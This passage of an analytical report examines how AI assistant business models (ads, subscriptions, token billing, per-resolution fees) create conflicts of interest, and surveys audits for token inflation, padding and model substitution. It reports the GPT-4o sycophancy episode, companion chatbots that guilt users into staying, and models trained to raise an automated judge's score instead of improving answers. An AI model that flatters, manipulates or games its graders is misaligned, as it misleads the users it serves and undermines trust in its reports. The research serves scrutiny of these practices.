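Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ruled out advertising on 4 February 2026, five days before OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT. In *Claude is a space to think*, the company promised that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations, advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and the answers would contain no unrequested product placements.

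Anthropic's main example is a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would go through possible causes, such as stress or habits. A provider funded by ads also has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Helping the user and selling something may often be compatible, but the user can't tell when they aren't. Anthropic adds that people reveal more to an assistant than to a search engine, often about sensitive matters, and that developers still have a poor understanding of how the goals they set affect a model's behaviour.

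These points apply most strongly to ads that influence answers. Anthropic has two other arguments against ads in a separate box, like those in ChatGPT. The first is that such ads reward a company for keeping people in the app, although the most useful conversation may be short. The second is that ad businesses tend to expand once their revenue enters the company's targets, so boundaries blur over time. OpenAI's first months with ads give the second argument some support. By August it was exploring "more native" ways for businesses to reach users, though it still kept ads out of the answers.

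Anthropic qualifies the pledge by accepting that transparent or opt-in ads might avoid some of these problems and that other companies may reasonably decide differently. It promises to be open about its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the policy, but it doesn't offer users a vote on the change.

Anthropic's ban on ads also leaves a gap in purchases and bookings, where AI intermediaries matter most. Anthropic wants Claude to handle these from start to finish, on the principle that the user, not an advertiser, should start any dealing with a third party. A commission on a hotel that the user asked Claude to book would satisfy that principle, and it would be neither a sponsored link nor an unrequested placement. It would conflict with the post's broader aim of preserving a state in which "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". But that aim is less definite than the ban on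 ads, and the post contains no explicit promise to refuse commissions.

Anthropic's pledge not to carry ads still held in late November 2026. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026), the share-offering document that the company filed on 26 October shows $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of the year, from metered use of its models and from subscriptions, with no ad tier or sponsored answers. A month later, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that the company still ruled out ads, but suggested that a stock-market listing and heavy financial commitments could test that position.

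Those commitments include at least $269 billion of computing that Anthropic must buy from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But Rijo also reports cash and short-term investments of about $132 billion at the end of June, so Anthropic has no urgent need for ad revenue. Anthropic also gives up less by forgoing ads than OpenAI would, because it has relatively few consumers to show them to. An analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* described Claude as solid among businesses but "just not competitive" as a consumer platform. Forgoing ads would be harder if Claude gained hundreds of millions of free users.

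### Perplexity gives up ads

Perplexity, an AI search company, began testing ads in 2024, as sponsored answers beneath its chatbot's own replies. By October 2025 it had stopped taking new advertisers, and its head of advertising had left within nine months of being hired, according to EMARKETER. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform* cites a Financial Times report of 17 February 2026 that the company was phasing ads out and had no plans for more.

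Perplexity gave trust as its reason for dropping ads. An executive said that ads led users to question every answer, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"*. Perplexity had placed sponsored material below the answer, much as ChatGPT does, yet OpenAI has reported no effect on its own trust measures. In an Ipsos poll cited by EMARKETER, 63% of US adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less, though stated distrust does not always change what people use.

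Trust was probably not Perplexity's only reason for dropping ads. The company had been struggling to earn money from AI search and already got most of its revenue from subscriptions, so it gave up a weak business to protect a stronger one. Its plans then cost between $20 and $200 a month. It kept a free tier, which it meant to fund through partnerships with device makers, according to The Deep View's *Perplexity shuns ads for enterprises, devices* (2026). A device maker's payment is much less likely than an advertiser's to depend on which hotel someone books, but these partnerships bring back a paying third party that has its own products to promote.

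Perplexity still ruled out paid inclusion when Qiu and Mei surveyed its documents in May 2026, so the change of policy appears to have lasted at least until then.

### What a provider gains from a renewal

Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, costs the provider $8 a month in computing and has a 10% chance of leaving each month. The provider's expected profit from him, counting the current month, is

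(fee − cost) / (monthly chance of leaving) = ($20 − $8) / 0.10 = $120.

The provider can increase the profit it expects from a subscriber by improving the service so that he stays longer. It can also give him reasons to stay that have little to do with quality, or spend less on serving him. If it cuts his computing costs to $5 a month and he doesn't notice, its expected profit from him is $150. The cut increases profit as long as his monthly chance of leaving stays below 12.5%.

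A subscription gives the provider less reason than advertising to prolong conversations. With advertising, each extra message is a chance to show another ad, but under a fixed fee it only adds cost. The most profitable subscribers rarely use the assistant and keep paying. However, people tend to cancel subscriptions they never use, so the provider still needs them to return often enough, and like the answers enough, to keep paying.

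### Approval and attachment

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. It withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Trials with a small share of users had gone well. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

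The flattery did not come from advertisers, because ChatGPT had no ads at the time. Subscriptions can't be blamed either, since most users paid nothing and any company wants to please its users. The episode does show that users' approval in the moment is a poor measure of how well an assistant serves them, and a provider that depends on renewals has a standing reason to pursue that approval. An intermediary trained to win it might tell a home buyer that his offer is sensible when it is $30,000 too high. He would enjoy the conversation and might never learn that the advice was bad. The quick withdrawal is somewhat reassuring, but the flattery was crude enough for users to mock it publicly, and a milder form could have lasted much longer.

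Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, show how a provider can directly exploit users' attachment. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 real farewells on six popular apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot replied with a manipulative message, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 US adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, because of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

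In the same experiments, the tactics also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to leave the app for good, especially when the chatbot was needy or coercive. A company paid by the minute of attention might accept losing some users, while one that depends on renewals has more reason to avoid clumsy tactics, but less reason to avoid subtle ones, which users resent less. One of the six apps, the wellness app Flourish, used none of these tactics, so the business does not require them. These results concern people seeking company, and a bill negotiator or travel agent has fewer opportunities to make users feel guilty.

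*Generative AI as Digital Media* (Abiri, 2025) groups chatbots with search engines and social media, whose business models often favour engagement over public welfare. Its proposed remedies include more competition and rules that make services work together. These would also help subscribers, because renewals give the provider less information about quality when leaving is inconvenient. For example, Anthropic's $20 Pro plan includes memory across conversations, which makes the assistant more useful but means that subscribers who switch may have to give a new assistant the same information again.

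### Less work for the same fee

Subscribers usually know the price of their plan but find it much harder to know how much work it buys. A lawsuit over Anthropic's Claude Max concerns this problem. Anthropic sold two versions of the plan, at $100 and $200 a month, and advertised them as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro. Those multiples applied to each five-hour session, while the weekly limits rose by less. According to *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026), the plaintiffs calculated that, for one Claude model, the $100 version gave 3.5 times Pro's weekly usage and the $200 version gave six times.

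If these figures are right, heavy users who chose a more expensive plan got less weekly use per dollar. The $100 monthly plan cost five times as much as the $20 Pro plan for 3.5 times the weekly use, and the $200 plan cost ten times as much for six times the use. A subscriber who needed long sessions but rarely reached the weekly limit could still have found a more expensive plan good value.

Anthropic argued that customers should have understood the multiples as applying per session, and that it had "never promised" fixed usage rates (Law360, *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*). In November 2026 the judge let claims of breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation go ahead, noting that the explanation was two links away from the main sales pages. He dismissed several others, including a claim that Anthropic had acted unfairly by tightening limits during billing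 periods. The ruling does not decide whether Anthropic misled anyone. But Constantin's account suggests that a fixed fee may guarantee users little, since the provider can keep the price the same and change how much service it covers.

Subscribers can see a usage limit when they reach it. A provider can also save money in less visible ways, without telling the user anything false, by passing a request to a smaller model, searching fewer sites or ending a negotiation after the first concession. In the hotel example, the provider saves $3 by stopping before it finds Hotel A.

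### When users do not notice weaker service

Anthropic tested its own staff on how well they could judge such differences. In Project Deal, 69 employees each had $100 to spend in a market where Claude agents bought and sold their belongings for them, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some employees had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, and others had one running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The people with Opus got measurably better deals, but those with Haiku did not seem to notice that they were doing worse.

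The market was small, the goods were cheap and the participants all worked for the company, so the size of the price gap is weak evidence about bargaining over rents or salaries. The failure to notice is easier to generalise, because a seller whose agent got a fair-sounding price for a bicycle could not see what a better agent would have got. That makes negotiation close to a pure credence good, and a provider on a fixed fee could use the weaker model for it and lose few renewals.

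Even the provider may take time to notice a decline. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure faults intermittently worsened Claude's answers. Anthropic acknowledged in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that it at first had trouble distinguishing users' complaints from normal variation in feedback, and that its evaluations had missed the problem. It also stated that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Nothing in the episode contradicts that, but a subscriber who received a worse answer could not have known whether the cause was a fault or an attempt to cut costs.

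Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about agents' performance, from benchmarks and word of mouth, although developers may tune their agents to the benchmarks. Benchmarks would help people choose between providers. To detect whether a provider has switched a plan to a cheaper model, testers would have to buy ordinary subscriptions and repeat the same tasks every month, without the provider knowing which accounts were theirs.

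### Whether people will keep paying

Most people don't pay for an assistant. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users. Shahidi and colleagues give reasons why charging users could become even harder.

Human agents can charge high percentage fees where one side's gain is the other's loss, partly because they make an extraordinary effort for a large reward, but software doesn't work harder for more money. Once extra computing stops improving the result much, a cheap agent does nearly as well as an expensive one, and Shahidi and colleagues think agents may then become free and ad-funded.

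Cheap agents make low prices likely, but this doesn't mean assistants will be free. They could instead charge a subscription of $2 a month. For advertising to prevail over subscriptions, advertisers have to offer more per user than most users will pay, after allowing for the trouble of signing up. Advertisers did so for search engines. Whether they will for assistants depends on how much they pay to reach people through them.

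The same paper also describes a force in the other direction. People's agents would read websites for them, skip the ads, and be harder to sway with puffery. Shahidi and colleagues therefore expect some websites to move from advertising to subscriptions. Sellers would need a new target for the money they now spend on attracting people's attention, and the agent is the obvious one. In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild describes a bad outcome, in which businesses pay for preferred access to consumers regardless of what those consumers want, and a good one, in which they spend the money on better products and on proving their quality.

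In November 2026 the head of the advertising company Criteo told AFP that many AI platforms would eventually adopt ads, according to Digital Journal's *Many AI companies will adopt advertising says ad chief* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the forecast is plausible because so many users pay nothing.

### People who cannot pay

Aguirre and colleagues worry that loyal assistants might be most easily available to people with money, which would widen existing inequalities. OpenAI uses ads to fund service for everyone else. Anthropic funds its free tier with revenue from paying customers. It also lists discounts for nonprofits and training for educators in over 60 countries, and says it may offer cheaper plans and regional prices. Free users of Claude don't see sponsored links, but they get less use, and Anthropic's commercial interest is in getting them to upgrade.

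Project Deal suggests that people with unequal access to agents can lose money as well as convenience. When two agents haggle over a bicycle, an extra $10 for one side comes from the other. A person with a free or basic agent may therefore do worse once his neighbours subscribe to better ones, even if his own agent is as good as before. A cheap ad-funded agent could be fairer than no agent in such a market, provided that the ads don't affect how it bargains.

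### Charging users and sellers together

A provider that charges users a subscription can still take payments from sellers. ChatGPT Go, for example, costs $8 a month in the United States and carries ads, while the $20 Plus plan does not. Advertisers may even value subscribers more than free users, because subscribers have shown that they have money and are willing to spend it online.

For now, keeping ads off the more expensive plans makes financial sense. OpenAI's advertising revenue reached an annualised $3 billion after Cyber Monday, or about $3 a year for each of ChatGPT's billion or so weekly users. The figure is higher per person who sees ads, since not all users do. A Plus subscriber pays $240 a year, so an extra $3 from ads would add little more than 1%, and a few cancellations would wipe out the gain. The calculation changes if ad revenue per user grows several times over, as OpenAI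 presumably hopes.

Commissions are more tempting, because a single booking can earn more than a month's fee. In the hotel example, the provider earned $24 more by sending the traveller to Hotel B instead of Hotel A. Suppose the traveller is also the subscriber described above, whose $120 value consists of $12 of profit already made this month and $108 from future renewals. If he would cancel on discovering the steering, it is still profitable whenever the chance of discovery is below about 22% ($24 / $108). With a uniform 2% commission, the provider gains only 80 cents from Hotel B, so steering is profitable only if that chance is below about 0.7%.

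So a subscription can restrain a provider that also takes commissions, and it works best when the commissions are small and users can easily spot the steering. It does little in a case like the traveller's, because he never sees Hotel A. Investors and suppliers can create similar conflicts without any payment per sale. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and resell its models, as Rijo points out, and Amazon is also a very large retailer. There is no evidence that these ties have affected Claude's shopping advice, but a ban on ads would not address the potential conflict.

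### What a binding promise would need

A promise that users could rely on would have to cover every payment that varies with what they see, choose or buy, including referral fees, commissions on purchases the user started, and paid results from outside tools. The provider would also have to disclose when it sells competing products or has investors that do.

Aguirre and colleagues doubt that contracts can secure loyalty, because terms such as "best interest" are hard to define and invite opportunistic lawsuits. A promise not to take money from sellers is easier to define, and an independent auditor could check the provider's accounts for payments from a hotel, for example, without having to judge the assistant's recommendations. The audit would not reveal flattery or a switch to a cheaper model, so it would protect users only against conflicts that come from sellers.

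A promise's wording matters, as does where it appears. In the Claude Max case, a contract claim based on specific multiples advertised to buyers survived, while the complaint about limits tightened during billing periods did not. This is one early ruling about usage, but it suggests that a provider that wants subscribers to be able to enforce "we accept no payment from sellers" should write it into their contracts for the whole period they have paid for.

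Company governance gives weaker protection against ads. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake generally elects most of the board, and the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Ordinary shareholders would therefore find it hard to force ads on Claude. But the stated purpose does not mention ads, and the directors could decide that ads help bring AI to more people, as OpenAI argues. A ban on ads in the company's charter would be harder to reverse than a blog post, especially if changing it required the trust's consent.

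Subscribers would also need a remedy. Anthropic sells an annual Pro subscription for $200, paid in advance. If the company changed its policy halfway through the year, the February pledge would entitle the subscriber to an explanation, but it does not mention a refund.

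## AI services billed per token or per resolved request

A provider that charges a subscription saves money by doing less work, while one that charges per token earns more by producing more tokens. It can also earn more by reporting more tokens than it produced, since it does the counting itself. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, which providers typically hide but still charge for. *CoIn* (2025) notes that this reasoning often accounts for most of the cost. The user sees an answer and a total, and can't tell how many tokens the model produced or how many the task needed.

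When an AI service charges per result, the bill doesn't depend on the amount of work, but someone has to decide when a result has occurred. In customer service, where such fees are already in use, the vendor often decides.

### Three ways to cheat on the bill

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) sets out the theory of credence goods. A seller such as a mechanic can supply too much by replacing parts that still work, supply too little by leaving a fault unrepaired, or charge for a part he never fitted.

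Suppose a user asks an AI intermediary to compare insurance policies. Doing the job properly takes 400,000 tokens from a strong model, for which the provider charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 per million to run. The provider also has a weaker model that costs $1 per million tokens to run.

| | Tokens produced | Tokens billed | Bill | Computing cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 400,000 | 400,000 | $4.00 | $1.60 | $2.40 |
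| Too much: padded reasoning | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $10.00 | $4.00 | $6.00 |
| Too little: stops early | 150,000 | 150,000 | $1.50 | $0.60 | $0.90 |
| Not supplied: false count | 400,000 | 700,000 | $7.00 | $1.60 | $5.40 |
| Weaker model, billed as the strong one | 400,000 | 400,000 | $4.00 | $0.40 | $3.60 |

Token billing discourages the provider from stopping early because doing so cuts its profit to $0.90. At a fixed price of $4 for the job, stopping early would raise its profit to $3.40. Swapping in the weaker model always makes the bill false, and it also gives the user too little service if that model misses a better policy.

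In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, a seller has no reason to supply the wrong amount if it earns the same margin whatever it supplies. Here the provider could charge a fixed $2.40 for the job plus $4 per million tokens, which is what the tokens cost it. An honest job would still cost $4.00, and padding would add nothing to the provider's profit. This works only if the user can verify both the token count and the provider's costs. Otherwise the provider can profit by overstating whichever one the user can't verify.

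### When more computation is worth paying for

A long bill can also reflect useful work. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, model a service that generates several candidate answers and delivers one. Charging for the candidates tends to encourage more of them, and a fixed price tends to encourage fewer. If the two prices do have these effects, metered billing is better for society when a correct answer is worth more than

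v* = (d·Δq⁻ + ℓ·Δτ + ΔC) / Δq⁺.

Generating more candidates changes the probability of a correct answer by Δq⁺, the probability of a wrong answer by Δq⁻, the waiting time by Δτ and the computing cost by ΔC. The loss from a wrong answer is d, and ℓ is the cost of waiting. Suppose extra candidates raise the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 75%, cost 50 cents, and change neither the chance of a wrong answer nor the wait. The threshold is then $0.50 / 0.05 = $10. The extra work is worthwhile for choosing an insurance policy, but probably not for choosing where to have lunch.

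Feng and Stiller also measured 106 programming tasks. For the three model deployments with archived price lists, metered bills grew faster than the cost of running the model in every configuration they measured. The suppliers as a group therefore earned more from each increase, whether or not it helped the user. How suppliers pay each other also matters, because the company that sells the answers often rents its computers from another. If it rents by the hour and charges users a fixed price, it has a direct reason to generate fewer candidate answers.

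### Charging for tokens the model never produced

The same text can be split into different numbers of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the charge for the word, even though the text and the cost of producing it would stay the same.

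Competition can make this worse. A provider that halves its price per token and doubles its reported token counts earns as much per answer as an honest rival, while looking half as expensive. Customers who compare price lists would move to the dishonest provider.

Artola Velasco and colleagues considered whether it would help to make the provider disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, so that a user could challenge a division of the text that the model would not plausibly have produced. They proved that finding the plausible division with the most tokens is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding that division. Using a simple shortcut, it could overcharge for a small Llama model's answers to 600 prompts by up to 11.2% without reporting an implausible division. That was under the loosest of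 three limits on which tokens the model may choose, and the figures under the tighter two were 1.8% and 0.28%. All three were measured with the model's wording made unusually varied, so they are a poor guide to ordinary use. Without disclosure, the provider could overcharge by far more.

They propose charging by the character, because "Damascus" has eight characters however it is split into tokens. They prove that if a bill adds up a price for each token, only prices based on the characters in the token remove the incentive to misreport. To switch, a provider would multiply its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At four characters per token, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters.

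If a provider charged by the character, its average margin would stay about the same, but its margin on each answer would vary. For the small Llama model, between 92% and 94% of answers remained profitable. The unprofitable ones had few characters per token, as answers in languages other than English often do, so a provider might want to charge more for those languages. Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that charging by the character doesn't stop a provider from making answers longer. It also does little to help users check charges for hidden reasoning, since they can't count characters they never see.

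A provider that misreports tokens breaks its own terms and risks its reputation, which is a good reason to expect more honesty from a large company than from an obscure one. Artola Velasco and colleagues counter that the market includes many small providers with little reputation to lose, and that firms have cheated even in heavily regulated industries, as when carmakers falsified emissions data.

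### Checking the token count

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for answers the auditor can read. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write each answer, and subtracts this from the reported number. A running score M starts at 1 and changes after each answer i:

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λᵢ × (reported tokens − expected tokens)).

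The weight λ sets how strongly each answer counts. An honest provider's differences average out to zero, so its score rarely climbs far. The auditor flags the provider when the score passes 20, which keeps the chance of a false accusation below 5%. If λ is 0.05 and the provider reports two extra tokens per answer, the score grows by 10% with each answer and passes 20 after 32 answers. In the experiments, the test detected misreporting within about 70 answers. The auditor needs the model's probabilities for each next token, so either the model's weights must be public or the provider must grant access.

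Hidden reasoning is harder to check. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes between overstating the number of hidden tokens and filling the reasoning with low-effort text. CoIn addresses both by giving an independent auditor numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens. The auditor counts the tokens and tests whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. CoIn detected inflated counts in up to 94.7% of cases. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates the length of the reasoning from the question and answer alone. This is easier for users, but similar questions can need very different amounts of reasoning. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that inflated bills can pass audits that rely on the provider's own evidence, and concluded that audits need evidence that the provider doesn't control.

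One safeguard is to have the provider prove its calculations. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a false token count can't be detected by reading the answer, and proposes a system in which the provider commits in advance to a model. An auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, then demands cryptographic proof that the provider ran that model and counted correctly. Checking a small random sample is enough. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and each check has only a 1% chance of catching a dishonest answer, about 3,000 checks will expose the provider with 95% probability. The prototype slowed the service by about 1%. The auditor doesn't need to see the model, but the provider has to agree to take part.

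### Detecting padded answers

Even a provider that counts every token correctly can instruct its model to be long-winded. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this on four open models. Each method made the average answer more than ten times as long on every model, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on average.

One test can detect padding without access to the provider's systems. An auditor asks each question twice, once normally and once with a request for a longer answer. A normal model writes noticeably more the second time, but a model that is already padding adds little. With 20 questions, the test detected 85.1% of cases, averaged over providers that padded anything from none to all of their answers. It falsely flagged models that weren't padding less than 2% of the time. The test works only if users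 can see all the text they pay for, so it can't detect padding in hidden reasoning.

Chen and colleagues ran the test on 15 commercial services that resell GPT models, and it flagged seven. They stress that this doesn't prove deliberate padding, and their detailed results give another reason for caution. All seven flagged services advertised GPT-5.4 or later models, while the four advertising the older GPT-4o mini scored zero. Six of the flagged services scored exactly at the threshold, which the researchers had set using a different family of models. The test may have flagged these services because newer GPT models respond less to a request for more length. Running the same questions through OpenAI's own service would help to check this.

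### Paying for one model and getting another

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) call it model substitution when a provider covertly replaces the advertised model with a cheaper one. They compare several ways to detect this and consider how a provider might evade them, for example by replacing the model only on randomly chosen requests.

Some evidence suggests that some unofficial resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined 24 access points sold by such companies, using four kinds of evidence, including the model's identifying "fingerprint" and its performance. It rated 11 as high risk because at least three kinds of evidence raised a warning. Nine were medium risk and four were low risk. A service could pass the fingerprint check and still give worse answers than the official one, so confirming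 the model's identity doesn't guarantee the same quality.

Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which makes substitution harder to prove. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for these differences. The auditor runs the claimed model on its own computers and measures how improbable each of the provider's answers is under that model. Different settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, while a substitute leaves individual answers that still look unusual after the auditor corrects for the shift. In tests with 200 requests, of which a substitute answered about a tenth, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services the researchers considered honest.

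The method did worst against an older version of the claimed Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform. When the auditor sent requests as an ordinary user would, the method never detected the older model if it answered a tenth of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time if it answered a quarter. With fixed settings and answers of at most 30 tokens, those rates were 42% and 78%. Users are also least likely to notice a discreet downgrade of this kind. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use the method on closed models such as Claude or GPT. For those, Cai and colleagues point to trusted hardware, which can certify what software is running, but the provider has to adopt it.

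### Bills that pass through an intermediary

An AI intermediary may buy tokens through a broker, which chooses a company to run the model. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who authorises at most two calls to a particular model, to draft and check a summary. The agent's software could add a third call, the broker could use a cheaper model, or the company running the model could inflate the token count. The broker could also charge twice for one genuine call and leave out the other, producing a bill on which every receipt is real and the total adds up.

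The TokenProv system starts from limits that the user signs in advance. The companies on both sides of each handover sign a record of it, and an auditor matches every call that a model provider accepted to exactly one charge. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempts to submit false evidence, and the service kept at least 94% of its normal speed. The auditor can detect an omitted call only if somebody has kept the record and submits it. The system can't determine whether an authorised call was useful. If the user allows 20 calls and the agent needed only five, an accurate bill can still include all 20.

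### Fees per resolved request

Intercom's Fin and its competitor Sierra are AI agents that answer customers' questions on behalf of businesses. The business chooses and pays for the agent, while its customers have to deal with the result. Intercom charges $0.99 per "outcome" for Fin, at most once per conversation, on top of a base plan that costs $49 a month and includes 50 resolutions.

| What happens after Fin replies | Fee |
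|---|---|
| The customer confirms that the answer helped | $0.99 |
| The customer falls silent for 24 hours after an answer | $0.99 |
| The customer leaves frustrated without asking for more help | $0.99 |
| The customer falls silent after a clarifying question | None |
| The customer asks for a human | None |
| Fin detects frustration and hands over to a human | None |
| Fin hands over because a procedure written by the business says so | $0.99 |

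Intercom therefore counts a request as resolved if the customer doesn't reply after getting an answer. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge. The terms don't mention customers who open a new conversation or call instead.

Stripe, which supplies Intercom's billing software, has published two different descriptions of the fee for Fin, Intercom's AI agent. *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes the fee as due only when a customer confirms that the answer worked. Another Stripe customer story also includes customers who don't ask for more help, which matches Fin's terms, so a business that read only the first description would expect a smaller bill.

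Sierra doesn't publish prices, and its listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace leaves both the price and the billing unit to private negotiation. According to Fin's *Sierra AI Pricing*, the definition of success also varies by contract, and outside estimates put a typical contract at $150,000 a year or more. These estimates call for some caution because Fin has an interest in making a rival look expensive. The trade publication Salesforce Ben reports that customers don't pay Sierra when its agent has to hand the work to a human, and that Salesforce has introduced a per-resolution fee for one of its own agents.

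### Who gains from the count

Suppose a business has used up its 50 included resolutions and then has another 1,000 conversations that month. In 500 of them, the customer confirms that the answer helped. Another 200 customers leave without replying because their problem is solved, 100 leave because they have given up, and 200 reach a human without triggering a fee. Under Fin's terms, the business pays for 800 resolutions, or $792. If it paid only for the 700 solved problems, the bill would be $693. If it paid only for confirmed answers, the bill would be $495, but the vendor would earn nothing for 200 problems it solved.

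The $99 overcharge is small, and the customers who gave up may lose much more. The business may not mind at first, because if a human reply costs it $6, it saves $5.01 each time a customer gives up on the agent instead of asking for a person. It loses later if those customers shop elsewhere, but customers tied into long contracts may not be able to leave.

The vendor also designs the agent, and small design choices affect how often the vendor gets paid. If the agent is unsure what a customer means, it can ask or guess. If the customer then leaves, the vendor earns $0.99 if the agent guessed and nothing if it asked. A more sensitive frustration detector would also cost the vendor fees. There is no evidence that Intercom has tuned Fin to collect more fees, and businesses can set their own rules for when Fin hands over to a human. But a business pays for the handover if it writes the rule into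 a procedure, and not if it puts the same rule in its general settings.

Some of the other results that vendors charge for conflict more directly with what customers want. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists saved cancellations and upsells alongside resolved conversations. If a gym pays for each saved cancellation, the vendor earns a fee when a member who contacts the agent to cancel ends up staying. The gym and the vendor both count this as a success, even though the member asked to leave.

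### The vendors' case, and a rival's objection

Vendors argue that charging per result puts the risk of failure on the company best able to reduce it. Sierra usually charges nothing for an unresolved conversation, and Stripe describes Fin's fee as tying Intercom's success to its customers' outcomes. This is an advantage over token billing, under which a vendor earns more from a long conversation that fails than from a short one that succeeds. Intercom also lets businesses cap the number of resolutions they pay for. Counting a conversation as resolved when the customer stops replying is defensible too, since many satisfied people leave without saying that they got what they needed.

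Siena, a rival vendor, objects that under per-resolution pricing the seller controls the definition of "resolved". It reports that almost every business leader it speaks to who uses this pricing says something like "We don't really trust what they call a resolution". Siena charges per conversation, so it has a commercial reason to repeat such complaints. Its method avoids arguments over what counts as resolved, but the vendor earns as much from a useless conversation as from a useful one. Fees based on savings raise a similar problem, because one side may control the baseline used to calculate them.

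### Paying on sampled quality

In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) propose paying the provider according to a quality score. The user doesn't have to know which model the provider ran, as long as the contract makes the better model more profitable for the provider.

In the simplest case each answer passes or fails a test, and the provider earns a payment B for a pass and nothing for a failure. It prefers the strong model if

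B × (pass rate of strong model − pass rate of weak model) ≥ cost of strong model − cost of weak model.

In the insurance example, the strong model costs $1.60 to run and the weak one $0.40. If they pass 90% and 60% of the time, B has to be at least $1.20 / 0.30 = $4.00. At exactly $4.00, the provider expects a profit of $2.00 with either model, so a slightly higher payment makes the strong one more profitable. If the weak model instead passes 80% of the time, B has to be at least $12.00, because the test is then less able to distinguish the two models. Such a small improvement may not be worth that much, and the user might do better to buy the weak model openly at a lower price.

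The user rarely knows the provider's exact costs. Saig and colleagues show that an upper limit on the cost difference is enough to design the contract, and that in their experiments this added little to what the user paid. For conversational tasks, where another language model scored the answers, the best such contract paid nothing for poor answers, a fixed amount for ordinary ones and extra for exceptional ones.

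Testing every answer may be too expensive, but the user can test a random sample instead. Testing one answer in ten and paying $40 for each that passes gives the provider the same average incentive as testing every answer and paying $4 for each that passes. This works only if the provider doesn't know in advance which answers the user will test, and it makes the provider's income less predictable. The test also has to measure what the user actually needs from an answer. A provider that earns more when an automated judge scores an answer highly may train its model to raise the score instead of improving the answers, much as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings contributed to flattery in GPT-4o.

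A business that uses Fin could apply this idea by asking for a contract that bases the bill on a customer survey. It would contact a random 100 of the 800 customers whose conversations Intercom counted as resolved and ask whether their problem was solved. If 87 or 88 said yes, it would pay for about 700 resolutions instead of 800. The vendor would then gain nothing, on average, from customers who gave up. With a sample of 100, chance could move the bill by about $50 in either direction, so both sides might prefer a larger sample. They would also have to agree on how to count people who don't reply, since a customer who gave up on the agent may well ignore the survey too.

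## Bill-negotiation agents that keep a share of the savings

A bill-negotiation service takes a user's broadband, cable or mobile bill, asks the provider for a discount, and keeps part of the savings, so it earns more when the user pays less. These savings look easier to measure than whether a support request was resolved, because the old and new prices both appear on bills.

Pine AI's agent makes the phone calls, waits on hold and haggles over bills for users. In March 2026, the company's *Simple pricing, pay only when it works* listed a fee of about 20% of the savings, with no charge for failure, and told users that "Our incentives are 100% aligned with yours."

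Pine and its users both gain from a lower price, but they can still disagree about how much work a discount is worth, what to give up for it, and how to measure the savings.

### What the services charge

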